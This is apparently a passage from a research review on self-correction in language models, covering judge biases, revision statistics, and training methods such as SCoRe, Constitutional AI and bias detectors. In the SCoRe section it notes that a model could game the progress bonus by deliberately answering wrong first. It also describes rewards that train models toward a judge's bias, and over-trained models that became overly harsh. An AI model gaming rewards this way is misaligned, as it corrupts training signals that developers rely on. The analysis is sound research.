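Huang and colleagues also found that some reported gains came from a poor first prompt. One task in *Self-Refine* required a text that used 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% of the concepts at the first attempt and 75.1% after self-correction. A loop that takes several model calls should also be compared with other ways of using the same number of calls. On GSM8K, a debate between copies of a model scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a simple majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%.

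The models in these experiments are long out of date, but the same questions about prompts and cost apply to newer studies.

### The self-correction blind spot

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it can't detect it or because it doesn't check. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these explanations by planting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message claims that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the claim appears at the start of the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. A model that corrects the error only in the user's message can evidently detect it.

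Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

A model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had a small or negative blind spot.

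Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui attributes the problem to training data. In the fine-tuning sets commonly used for ordinary chat models, the median example contains no words that might signal a change of mind, such as "Wait" or "However". In two sets generated by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples from one of these sets reduced its blind spot by 76%.

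Tsui also found that the activations of two small models differed in a consistent direction depending on whether an error was in the user's turn or the model's. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for user errors made the models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in that direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

The 64.5% figure applies to planted errors. Tsui also collected real mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of these. Moving a real mistake out of the model's own turn therefore helps models catch a few, and they may lack the knowledge to catch the rest.

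Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) found less of a problem in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They altered steps in models' chains of thought, and a range of open models, including models without training for long reasoning, often recovered within the same reply. Some of the difference may arise because a model has more chance to notice an error while it is still working than after it has stated its answer, but neither study tested this.

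### When a second look helps

Whether revision pays depends on how often it repairs errors and how often it spoils correct answers. Let *a* be the model's initial accuracy, *r* the share of its errors that revision repairs, and *h* the share of its correct answers that revision spoils. After revision the model keeps a(1 − h) of its correct answers and gains (1 − a)r from its errors, so

new accuracy = a(1 − h) + (1 − a)r.

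Subtracting *a* gives the change, (1 − a)r − ah. Revision therefore helps only if

(1 − a)r > ah, or equivalently r/h > a/(1 − a).

If a model is right half the time, revising its answers improves its accuracy when the share of wrong answers it corrects is larger than the share of right answers it spoils. A model that is right 90% of the time has nine right answers for every wrong one, so the share it corrects must be more than nine times the share it spoils. This also explains the early gains with an answer key, which kept the model from spoiling any right answers (*h* = 0).

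In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted the wrong answers that 29 open-weight models corrected and the right answers they spoiled when revising. The models were tested on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause. The published counts for four of these cases give the following rates.

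| Model and test | Right at first (*a*) | Errors repaired (*r*) | Correct answers spoiled (*h*) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 points |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 points |

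The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors. The smaller model also changed nearly a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones, but it still gained 25.5 points because it had so few correct answers to begin with. The larger model started with 2,921 correct answers and 349 errors. It corrected 122 errors but changed 159 correct answers (5.4%) to wrong ones, so it got worse overall. To break even, it would have had to keep that rate below 4.2%.

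The large gain on GSM8K calls for some caution because the starting score of 17.4% is suspiciously low. Llama-2-70B, an older but larger model, solved 62% of a sample from the same test in experiments by Huang and colleagues. Much of the gain may come from problems that the 8B model would have solved on its first attempt with a better prompt or more room to write. Zhang could also recheck only two cases from the raw records, and neither is in the table.

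The wording of the request changes how often a model corrects wrong answers and how often it spoils correct ones. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for reviewing the same initial answers on BoolQ, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, while instructions that pressed the model to switch spoiled more additional answers than they corrected.

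A developer could try to have the model revise only the answers that need it. Zhang trained small classifiers, or *gates*, to pick out these answers using features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% on BoolQ without revision, 72.3% when it revised every answer, and 86.0% with a gate. On Corr2Cause, however, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 56.1% to 83.7%, and its gate prevented all of that improvement. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because it is unclear from some of the surviving records whether the test questions were separate from those used to build the gates.

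### Why the task matters

Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on SAT problems, in which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding the values is hard, but checking them only requires working through the formula. Self-correction raised all five models' scores. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Mistral Large rose from 34.6% to 65.0%.

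Results on multiple-choice questions were much weaker. The table below shows repair and spoiling rates calculated from the published figures for Claude Haiku 4.5. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and HLE is a set of expert-level questions.

| Test | Right at first | Errors repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
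| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| HLE, multiple choice | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |

On HLE, the model changed about three quarters of its correct answers, yet its score still rose slightly. The increase was not statistically significant, and the pattern looks more like guessing again than correcting mistakes.

Across the tasks in BBEH, gains were larger where answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65) and where the task needed more reasoning (0.54). LLM judges rated both properties, and they may have distortions of their own. On tasks rated low on both, such as recommending a film, scores rose little or fell. In the word game Codenames, where many clues could work, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell.

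This is a poor sign for evaluative judgements, since many of them have no procedure as definite as checking a formula. A judge comparing two explanations of a scientific idea has to weigh clarity, completeness and accuracy, and on a second look it may simply weigh them differently. But to correct a bias, a judge might only need to recognise that one known cue should not count, rather than find every kind of error.

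### Self-debiasing and advance warnings

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, applied the loop to biased verdicts. In the paper's *self-debiasing* method, the judge first gives a verdict without explanation. The same model then receives the question, the answers and the verdict, and reasons step by step about whether a particular bias affected the choice. It then reads this analysis and judges again. The alternative, *bias-aware prompting*, uses one call and warns the judge about the bias before it decides.

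The researchers tested three models on seven biases, with 500 items per bias. The scores below are the percentage of correct verdicts, except for position bias, where they show how often the verdict stayed the same when the answers swapped places. Each cell gives the score with the standard prompt, then with a warning, then with self-critique.

| Bias | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
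|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0 / 95.2 / 98.6 | 95.0 / 94.4 / 95.8 | 76.4 / 75.4 / 91.6 |
| Position | 87.4 / 85.6 / 91.8 | 80.0 / 83.9 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 86.4 / 87.8 |
| Bandwagon | 95.4 / 96.8 / 97.4 | 88.4 / 89.0 / 92.8 | 90.2 / 95.8 / 96.2 |
| Sentiment | 86.4 / 90.8 / 89.8 | 86.2 / 86.0 / 89.4 | 78.9 / 81.2 / 82.5 |
| Authority | 78.8 / 90.6 / 84.4 | 71.2 / 82.8 / 82.4 | 51.0 / 74.8 / 65.6 |
| Assertiveness | 99.0 / 99.0 / 99.4 | 92.4 / 96.0 / 96.2 | 92.8 / 96.4 / 96.2 |
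| Formatting | 97.6 / 96.8 / 98.4 | 95.2 / 94.6 / 97.2 | 91.2 / 90.8 / 95.6 |

Self-critique improved 20 of the 21 scores, all but gpt-oss-120b's on position. The warning improved 13 and lowered seven. Yin and colleagues report no significance tests. Claude's score for self-critique on position varies by up to 1.4 points between their tables, and three of the 20 gains are smaller than that. Still, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce 20 improvements out of 21.

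The cause of the gains is less clear. The first prompt forbids the judge to explain its choice, whereas the critic reasons step by step, so some of the improvement may come simply from reasoning about the answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found that requiring a step-by-step analysis before the verdict raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 7.3 points, without a second look. However, the models Yin and colleagues tested kept their default reasoning settings, so they may have done some reasoning before the first verdict. Comparison with a judge that wrote out its reasoning once, with no mention of bias, would have shown how much the critique adds.

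The critic's prompt also names the bias to look for, which the first prompt does not. Huang and colleagues objected to *Self-Refine* on these grounds. The warning partly answers this objection, because it names the bias at the start and self-critique still beat it in 15 of 21 cases. But naming the bias did contribute to the gains on length and authority. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude's critic to look for any systematic bias instead, the gain fell from 4.6 points to 0.8 on length and from 5.6 to 2.0 on authority. The unnamed version did as well as the named one on position and sentiment. A list of all seven biases worked about as well as the exact name on authority and nearly as well on length, which is useful for a developer who doesn't know in advance which bias will matter.

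### The authority case

The warning did best against authority bias. Yin and colleagues took questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and had a model add invented citations and scholarly language to the wrong answers. Of 500 such items, Claude Opus 4.6 got 394 right and 106 wrong with the standard prompt. Self-critique repaired 28 of the 106 and spoiled no correct verdicts, so r is 26.4%, h is zero, and the formula gives

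0.788 + 0.212 × 0.264 = 0.844.

The warning repaired 62, or 58.5%. Its final accuracy of 90.6% corresponds to 453 correct verdicts, which implies that it spoiled three.

Self-critique repaired so few because the critic often noticed the problem and then dismissed it. It typically recognised that the citation was fabricated and the claim false, but still concluded that the verdict was unbiased, because the answer was relevant to the question. In the published example, the question asks what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism in the *Lancet* confirmed. The judge chose the answer saying that the paper documented a link with vaccination. The critic noted that the paper was fraudulent, but decided that the judge had probably chosen the answer for its relevance. (The example isn't a typical item, since the paper was real until its retraction and the question itself presumes a link.)

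The instructions make this outcome likely. The critic has to decide whether the verdict shows bias, and to answer "No" in ambiguous cases. But the first verdict is only a choice between two answers, with no sign of what influenced it, and almost any wrong choice can be explained without bias. The model then sees the earlier verdict and a finding of "no bias" when it makes its final decision. The warning only states that citations do not make an answer more correct, so the judge does not have to work out what influenced a verdict.

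The test may also overstate how well both methods work. In the authority, assertiveness and formatting tests, the misleading feature is always on the wrong answer. A judge that learned from the warning to reject any answer with a citation would get every authority item right. Many of the typed decision models that Lukassen and colleagues tested did penalise citations in this way. The same design keeps *h* low, because distrusting citations can't count against a correct answer that has none. Adding items with a citation on the correct answer would show whether the warning led Claude to ignore citations or to penalise them.

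### Does the judge already know better?

Yin and colleagues argue that the earlier failures of self-correction don't carry over to bias. They say a model that makes a reasoning error may be unable to find the right answer, whereas a biased judge knows how to evaluate fairly but doesn't do so by default.

The authority case gives this some support. The warning contained no facts about phones, vaccines or the questions' other subjects, yet Claude then corrected 62 of its 106 errors. If it did so by weighing the claims, it already had the knowledge it needed. But it could also have done so by rejecting whichever answer had a citation, and 44 errors remained. Unlike JudgeBiasBench, the study doesn't report how the judge did on the same answers before they were rewritten, so some of the 106 errors may be due to a lack of knowledge.

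The contrast with reasoning errors is also too sharp. The models in Tsui's experiments had learned that 1 + 1 is 2 but still left the wrong sum in their own replies. Reasoning errors, like biased verdicts, can therefore persist despite what a model has learned. Revision depends on whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether the prompt gets the model to use it. Both can vary from item to item within a single bias.

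A model may fail to correct a judgement even when it has the right answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) took problems that small models had failed, showed each model its faulty reasoning and the correct answer, and asked it to write itself a hint that did not reveal the answer. When the models tried again with their own hints, accuracy rose by only 4.4% on average, and longer hints were associated with smaller gains. The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about a model like Claude Opus 4.6, and the task was harder because the hints could not reveal the answer. Still, the critic in the authority case failed in a similar way. It recognised that the claim was false, but the final verdict did not change.

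### Leniency towards the first verdict

A model that reviews its own verdict may also judge it too leniently. To test for this, Yin and colleagues told the critic in one condition that the verdict was its own and in another that it came from a different model. For every bias, Claude's results in the two conditions differed by at most 0.8 points, and the researchers conclude that self-preference does not explain the gains.

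That conclusion is reasonable for the label, but in *Self-Attribution Bias* leniency depended on whose conversational turn contained the work, and hardly on the stated author. Tsui's experiments also varied the conversational role, not the stated author. In the prompts that Yin and colleagues published, the earlier verdict appears as text inside a new request in both conditions, so the control can't show whether the verdict's placement affects the critic.

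Asking for the critique in a new request may have protected the critic from this kind of leniency. A developer who asks for it as a follow-up in the same conversation could lose that protection. The missing test is to leave the first verdict in the model's own turn and count how many of the 106 errors the critic repairs, compared with 28 in the new request.

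## Can the act of revising be trained?

Prompting a model to reconsider its answer is an unreliable way to get it to revise, so developers have tried to train revision. They have fine-tuned models on their own rewritten answers, rewarded them for better second attempts, trained separate critics, and trained a critic and a writer together. All of these methods need a signal of what counts as an improvement, and they can correct only the faults that this signal detects.

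### Fine-tuning on rewritten answers

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to make Anthropic's assistant less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. They took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it requests designed to draw out harmful replies. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify anything harmful or illegal in its reply, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy. When they ask it to rewrite the reply, it advises against the hacking.

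Each round's instructions came from one of 16 written principles, the "constitution", drawn at random. The researchers ran four rounds on each of 182,831 requests. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the requests paired with the rewritten replies, along with ordinary helpful answers to preserve its helpfulness.

These pairs contain neither the bad first reply nor the critique, so the fine-tuned model learns to give the rewritten kind of reply straight away. This helps prevent bad replies, but it may leave the model no better at correcting one it has already given. Crowdworkers found the fine-tuned model less harmful than the helpful-only model, though more harmful than one trained on human labels of harm.

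Large models did about as well when they rewrote their replies without a critique. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its rewrites were generally less harmful than the originals. A better rewrite is therefore weak evidence that the critique correctly described the original's fault.

In a second stage, a model compared pairs of replies against the principles, and its choices were used to train a preference model that provided the reward for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers rated the resulting models less harmful than models trained on human labels. With too much training, the models became overly harsh or included stock reassurances in most replies to harmful requests, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". In both stages, the correction signal came from a model's interpretation of the principles. People wrote the principles and tested the results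 but did not label individual replies for harm.

### Rewarding a better second attempt

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to revise its own answers. Their method, SCoRe, came out of an attempt to fine-tune Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on recorded corrections. They had the model answer problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, then told it there might be an error and had it try again. They fine-tuned it either on the records in which a wrong answer became right, or on wrong answers they had paired with right ones. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone.

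The repair and spoiling rates below are calculated from the published results.

| Training | Right at first | Errors repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 41.4% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 12.1% | 35.4% | 41.2% |
| Successful corrections, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 5.6% | 4.1% | 54.0% |
| Paired wrong and right answers | 52.4% | 11.3% | 6.9% | 54.2% |
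| Paired answers, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 0% | 0% | 55.0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 14.5% | 2.3% | 64.4% |

Kumar and colleagues identify two reasons why training on recorded corrections fails. One is *distribution shift*. The recorded mistakes come from the model as it was before training, and as fine-tuning went on, the model got better at correcting those mistakes and worse at correcting the ones it now made. The other is *behaviour collapse*, in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then repeat it. In the fifth row of the table, revision changed no answer from right to wrong or wrong to right.

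Reinforcement learning addresses distribution shift because the model trains on its current mistakes. It does not prevent collapse, because a model can get full reward on the training problems by answering correctly the first time and repeating that answer, without learning to correct mistakes.

SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and penalises the model if its first attempts drift from those of the original model. Since the model can't gain by perfecting its first answer, it has to learn to change it. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt earns

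r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁).

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026) rebuilt SCoRe as a baseline and set α to 10. With this setting, the model receives a reward of 11 for correcting a wrong answer, 1 for keeping a right one, 0 for repeating a wrong one, and −10 for changing a right one to a wrong one.

A model could exploit this bonus by deliberately getting the first attempt wrong. A wrong answer followed by a right one earns a total reward of 11, while two right answers earn only 2. The results show little sign of this. First-attempt accuracy on MATH rose from 52.6% to 60.0%. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, while second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%.

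On MATH, SCoRe mostly taught the model when to leave an answer alone. The untrained model's accuracy fell 11.2 points on its second attempt, while the trained model's rose 4.4. Of that 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points came from spoiling fewer right answers and 1.2 from repairing more wrong ones. The test had 500 problems, so the trained model's gain was the net result of 29 repaired answers and 7 spoiled ones. Without the bonus, the second attempt gained 2.6 points instead of 4.4, a difference of only nine problems.

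With SCoRe, correcting answers also improved results more than using the same compute to draw extra answers for a majority vote. With 32 responses per problem, a vote over independent answers gained 7.4 points, while drawing 16 answers and correcting each one once gained 10.5.

The correction signal is an answer key, which the model has during training but not in use.

### Successors to SCoRe

In SCoRe, the model makes a second attempt every time. In *PAG* (2025), the model first writes a check of its answer and revises only if the check finds a fault. This builds in the kind of gate that Zhang trained separately and removes the need for two training stages. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains the check directly, by alternating between periods in which the model answers questions and periods in which it judges the answers it has just given. This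 comes close to training a model to evaluate its own work, but the model judges only whether an answer is correct.

Researchers differ on how to reward the two attempts. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains a model to write code that reproduces a chart. It considered rewarding both attempts and adding a bonus when the second was better, but got the best performance by scoring only the final attempt. Early in training, the model writes several revisions of the same first attempt, which focuses this stage on revision, as SCoRe's first stage does.

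*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) trains a model to choose where to cut off a failed answer. The method discards the text after the cut and adds a user message asking the model to resolve the problem concisely, and the model continues in a new turn. The reward for a cut is the share of several continuations that reach the right answer. Using a new turn fits Tsui's finding that models correct an error more readily when it is outside their own reply.

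Training a model to revise doesn't give it abilities it lacks. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models that reasoned poorly in Korean, then gave them problems along with incorrect solutions. The models neither learned to correct themselves in Korean nor reasoned better in it. A judge that can't compare decimals would probably fail in the same way.

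Rewards in this work usually come from checks a program can run, such as comparing answers with an answer key or, in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025), running software tests. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) concludes from the earlier literature that this feedback on outcomes is what makes the training work. No such check exists for a verdict on which of two essays is better, so training a judge to revise that verdict requires another source of correct verdicts.

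### A separate bias detector

One way to get correct verdicts is to start with pairs of answers where the better one is known, then add a misleading cue. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025) used such pairs in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* to train the Reasoning-based Bias Detector (RBD), a small model that reviews a judge model's verdicts. The judge needs no training, so the method also works with closed commercial models.

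The researchers prepared two versions of each item, one with a biasing cue and one without, for four biases. For length bias, the original version paired a correct worked solution to a maths problem with a wrong one. The biased version cut the correct solution down to its final answer, about 2 tokens (words or parts of words) against 139. For position bias, they swapped the order of the answers, and for bandwagon bias, they added a claim that a majority preferred the worse answer, much as JudgeBiasBench does. For sentiment bias, GPT-4o rewrote the right answer in a sad or frustrated tone and the wrong ones in a cheerful tone. The researchers labelled a verdict "biased" if the judge was right on the original version and wrong on the altered one, and "not biased" otherwise.

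A reasoning model then served as the teacher for distillation. It received the altered item, the type of bias, and the judge's name and verdict, and wrote an analysis that ended by stating whether the verdict was biased. The researchers kept the roughly 1,670 analyses whose conclusions matched the label and fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce them. The correction signal therefore comes from the label, while the teacher supplies the explanation. An analysis that reached the right label for a poor reason would also have passed this filter.

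In use, the detector checks each new verdict for bias. If it finds none, the verdict stands. Otherwise, the judge receives the detector's analysis and decides again, and the cycle repeats until the detector finds no bias or the cycle reaches a limit.

The 8-billion-parameter detector raised the accuracy of eight judges by an average of 37.2 points on length bias, 9.9 on bandwagon bias and 8.5 on sentiment bias. For position bias, the share of items that judges got right in both orders rose by 7.2 points.

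Some of the gain on length can't come from removing bias. With the detector's help, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the altered items rose from 20.2% to 92.0%, but it judged both the original and altered versions correctly on only 44.0%. On the other 48%, it was right on the altered pair but had been wrong on the original, where the two answers were of similar length. The detector's analysis compares the answers, so it may have worked out the maths for the judge. Consistent with this, GPT-4o's accuracy on length rose from 71.6% to 76.4% with only the label, and to 91.2% with the full analysis. The detector therefore seems to correct other judgement errors as well as bias.

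Another possible explanation is that the detector had learned a shortcut, since the shorter answer was always correct in the length items. The researchers tested this with new items in which the longer answer, or the majority's choice, was always correct. A detector trained on labels alone got most of these wrong, including every length item. The detector trained on written analyses remained accurate, so it had learned more than to distrust long or popular answers.

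Judges don't always revise a biased verdict after a warning, and larger models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were more likely to keep theirs. When GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku kept their verdicts, they were wrong more often than the other judges.

### How the detector transfers to new biases and judges

In 2026, Yin and colleagues tested the same 8-billion-parameter detector on newer judges, alongside their untrained self-critique. Three of the seven biases they tested (authority, assertiveness and formatting) were absent from the detector's training. The table shows the change in points compared with the standard prompt.

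| Bias | In training? | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Yes | +3.8 | +2.2 | +13.0 |
| Position | Yes | −5.4 | −3.8 | −23.3 |
| Bandwagon | Yes | +1.0 | +3.0 | +2.4 |
| Sentiment | Yes | +1.2 | +2.0 | +3.4 |
| Authority | No | +2.4 | +6.4 | +10.8 |
| Assertiveness | No | 0.0 | −1.0 | −1.2 |
| Formatting | No | −2.6 | −1.2 | −2.6 |

On the three new biases, the detector lowered performance in five of nine cases, though by only 1.0 to 2.6 points, and its gains on authority bias were larger. But untrained self-critique improved performance in all nine cases, so the detector's training gave it no general advantage on unfamiliar biases.

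The largest losses are on position, a bias the detector was trained on, so unfamiliar cues can't be the whole explanation. The judges had also changed. Before the detector's help, the eight older judges had consistency scores between 35% and 60% on position, while the three newer ones scored between 80% and 87%. With a better judge, the detector has fewer errors to correct and more correct verdicts that it could make wrong.

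The best detector, with 14 billion parameters, classified 82.8% of verdicts correctly on a test set in which half were biased. Suppose it is equally accurate on biased and unbiased verdicts, and 5 of every 100 verdicts it reviews are biased. It would catch about 4 of those 5 but wrongly flag about 16 of the other 95. Wrongly flagging a verdict does harm only if the judge changes it, but a detector for a judge that is rarely biased needs training on realistic proportions of biased and unbiased verdicts.

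Yin and colleagues expect that a detector would do better on the three new biases if it were trained on them. A developer would then have to know about each bias first and would need new labelled pairs for it.

### Training a critic and a writer together

Essays and research reports usually have no answer key. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) trained a critic model on such tasks by rewarding criticism that a particular writer model can use. In a preliminary test, a judge model rated criticism from larger critics more highly, but it hardly improved the same writer model's revisions. Larger writer models improved much more when given the same criticism.

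Let x be the instruction, y₀ the first draft, c the critique and y₁ the revision. A judge model, gpt-oss-120B, reads all four. It first scores whether the critique is valid, whether the writer followed it, whether the criticised aspect improved, and whether the result still fits the instruction. It then gives the overall score that serves as the critic's reward:

T = J(x, y₀, c, y₁), from 1 to 10.

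The critic writes four critiques of the same draft, and the same writer revises the draft once for each. If the rewards are r₁ to r₄, training compares each with the average of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.

Scores of 8, 6, 6 and 4 give values of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so training makes the first critique more likely and the last less likely. After the critic has learned from many drafts, the writer trains on pairs in which the revision beat the first draft in a separate comparison. The two then take turns training for three rounds. As in *Constitutional AI*, the writer learns to produce something like the revised text on its first attempt, while the critic learns to guide revision.

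The score T is a judgement of the whole episode. Kim and colleagues also tried a simpler reward, the improvement from y₀ to y₁. With this reward, the critic could get credit it hadn't earned, because a capable writer may improve a draft while ignoring the critique. After training with the simpler reward, the writer scored 75.63 on WritingBench, a test of writing tasks, up from 72.33. It scored slightly higher with T, at 75.96, and reached 76.72 with alternating training.

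An experiment on revision that didn't train the writer further gives better evidence that the content of a critique matters. Asking for a revision with no critique raised the average score by 0.97 points. A critique written for a different text raised it by 0.55, and the right critique raised it by 2.78. About a third of the gain from the right critique could therefore come from rewriting alone. Studies of self-critique in judges need the same no-critique control.

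The correction signal here comes from gpt-oss-120B's judgements. Claude Opus 4.8 also scored 800 of the training episodes and picked the same best critique for 89.5% of prompts. Three people compared texts written for 50 prompts, and they preferred the writer trained with T in 42 cases and the original writer in 3, with 5 ties. The gains are therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one judge, but they could still reflect a preference that both models and the readers share, such as one for longer texts.

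### One model as writer and critic

Fan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AudioRSI*, removed the separate judge. They trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that can process sound, to answer questions about recordings. For each question the model writes eight chains of reasoning with answers, and a copy of the model compares them in pairs while listening to the same recording. A win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. For K responses, the self-critique reward for response k is its average result against the others:

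R_critique(k) = (1/(K − 1)) × Σ r(k, j), summed over all j ≠ k.

A response with four wins, two ties and one loss gets 5/7, or about 0.71. The full reward adds an answer-key term and a formatting term:

R_total = [answer is correct] + [format is valid] + R_critique.

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer in the right format can therefore score at most 2, by winning every comparison, while a right answer in the same format scores at least 2 even if it loses them all. So no critic, however bad, can make a wrong answer score higher than a right one in the same format.

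Every 200 steps, the current model replaces the critic if it is at least as accurate as the old critic on a batch of training questions. The model scored 76.1% on MMAU test-mini, a benchmark of questions about sound, music and speech, compared with 74.6% with the answer key and format reward alone and 75.1% with a different model as a fixed judge. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the researchers compared refresh intervals on the same benchmark, so a lead of 1.0 or 1.5 points is weak evidence. Three annotators agreed with the critic in all four cases they examined, but four cases are too few to measure its reliability.

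### When the reward shares the distortion

Suppose a judge that overrates length provides the reward. Write the reward for an answer as Q + bZ, where Q is its quality, Z its length, and b how much the judge overrates each unit of length. A revision changes the reward by

ΔQ + bΔZ.

Cutting padding without affecting quality lowers the reward, and adding padding raises it. Training on this reward teaches the model to lengthen its answers when it revises them.

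The same problem arises when a model learns to revise verdicts. If a biased labeller marks the longer of two answers as correct when the shorter one is better, SCoRe's reward with α set to 10 gives a judge 11 points for switching from the short answer to the long one. It deducts 10 points for the opposite switch, which corrects the distortion. The judge would learn to revise towards the bias while its measured rate of self-correction went up.

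A model is therefore unlikely to learn to correct a distortion from a reward that consistently shares it. It might still improve if the distortion is small compared with real differences in quality, or if a habit learned on unaffected items carries over to affected ones, but none of these studies tested either possibility.

The check has to come from a source whose mistakes are unrelated to the distortion. An answer key can provide this check, but only for correctness. In *AudioRSI*, correct and well-formatted answers differ in reward only through the self-critique score, so the key can't offset the critic's stylistic preferences. Wording that signals an explicit justification appeared in 22.2% of the reasoning from the model trained with self-critique, compared with 3.5% for the version trained without it. Fan and colleagues attribute such changes to the critic's preference for explicit,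 evidence-based reasoning. That preference may be a good one, but training would spread an irrelevant preference in the same way.

When there is no answer key, developers can build pairs of answers in which they know the cue and which answer it favours. The cue has to appear on better answers as often as on worse ones, so that a model can't succeed by always rejecting it. Zhou and colleagues also used such pairs to train judges' verdicts directly, without a separate critic. A second judge or a human rater is a weaker check than these pairs, because either may share the model's preference.

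One check at the start isn't enough. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes a model that trained on its own outputs, using a pass-or-fail grader for code. Its performance on the measure it was training for improved at first, then collapsed. *AudioRSI* guards against this by testing accuracy before each change of critic, but that test would miss a critic's growing bias when choosing among correct answers. To detect a bias towards length, a developer could also test each new critic on pairs of equally good answers that differ only in length and aren't used in the reward. If the new critic favoured the longer answer more often than the old one did, the developer would keep the old one.

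## Can judges and reward models be trained to be less biased?

Researchers have tried to make judges' first verdicts fair, so that they don't need revising. They have retrained judges on misleading examples, had groups of models train one another, and edited the numbers a model computes while reaching a verdict. These methods usually reduce the bias they target, but they can overcorrect, so that a judge that used to overrate a feature starts to penalise it.

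### Training on answers with a misleading feature

Zhou and colleagues, who built JudgeBiasBench, also developed *bias-aware training*. They take ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected answers and have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add an attractive but irrelevant feature. In one pair, a user asks for "2 plus 2 but spooky". The preferred answer is 4, given in a spooky voice, and the rewritten one is "undoubtedly" 666. A judge that favours confident wording will get this pair wrong, and training can then correct the judge.

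Some rewrites make the rejected answer better than the preferred one. When a user wrote "I want to argue with you", a rewrite meant only to add attractive formatting produced a useful guide to debating. GPT-4o therefore checks each pair and discards those where the rejected answer is now better. Two PhD students reviewed 100 of the remaining pairs and found that the preferred answer was still better in 96%. In 87%, the rewrite had the intended feature and was otherwise faithful to the original answer.

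For judges that write out their verdicts, the main training step is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The judge first learns to imitate reasoning written by GPT-4o. It then writes a group of verdicts on the same pair of answers, and each verdict receives a reward for picking the better answer and following the required format. GRPO scores each verdict relative to its group, as Kim and colleagues did with critiques. This score is the *advantage*, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation, where rᵢ is the verdict's reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards.

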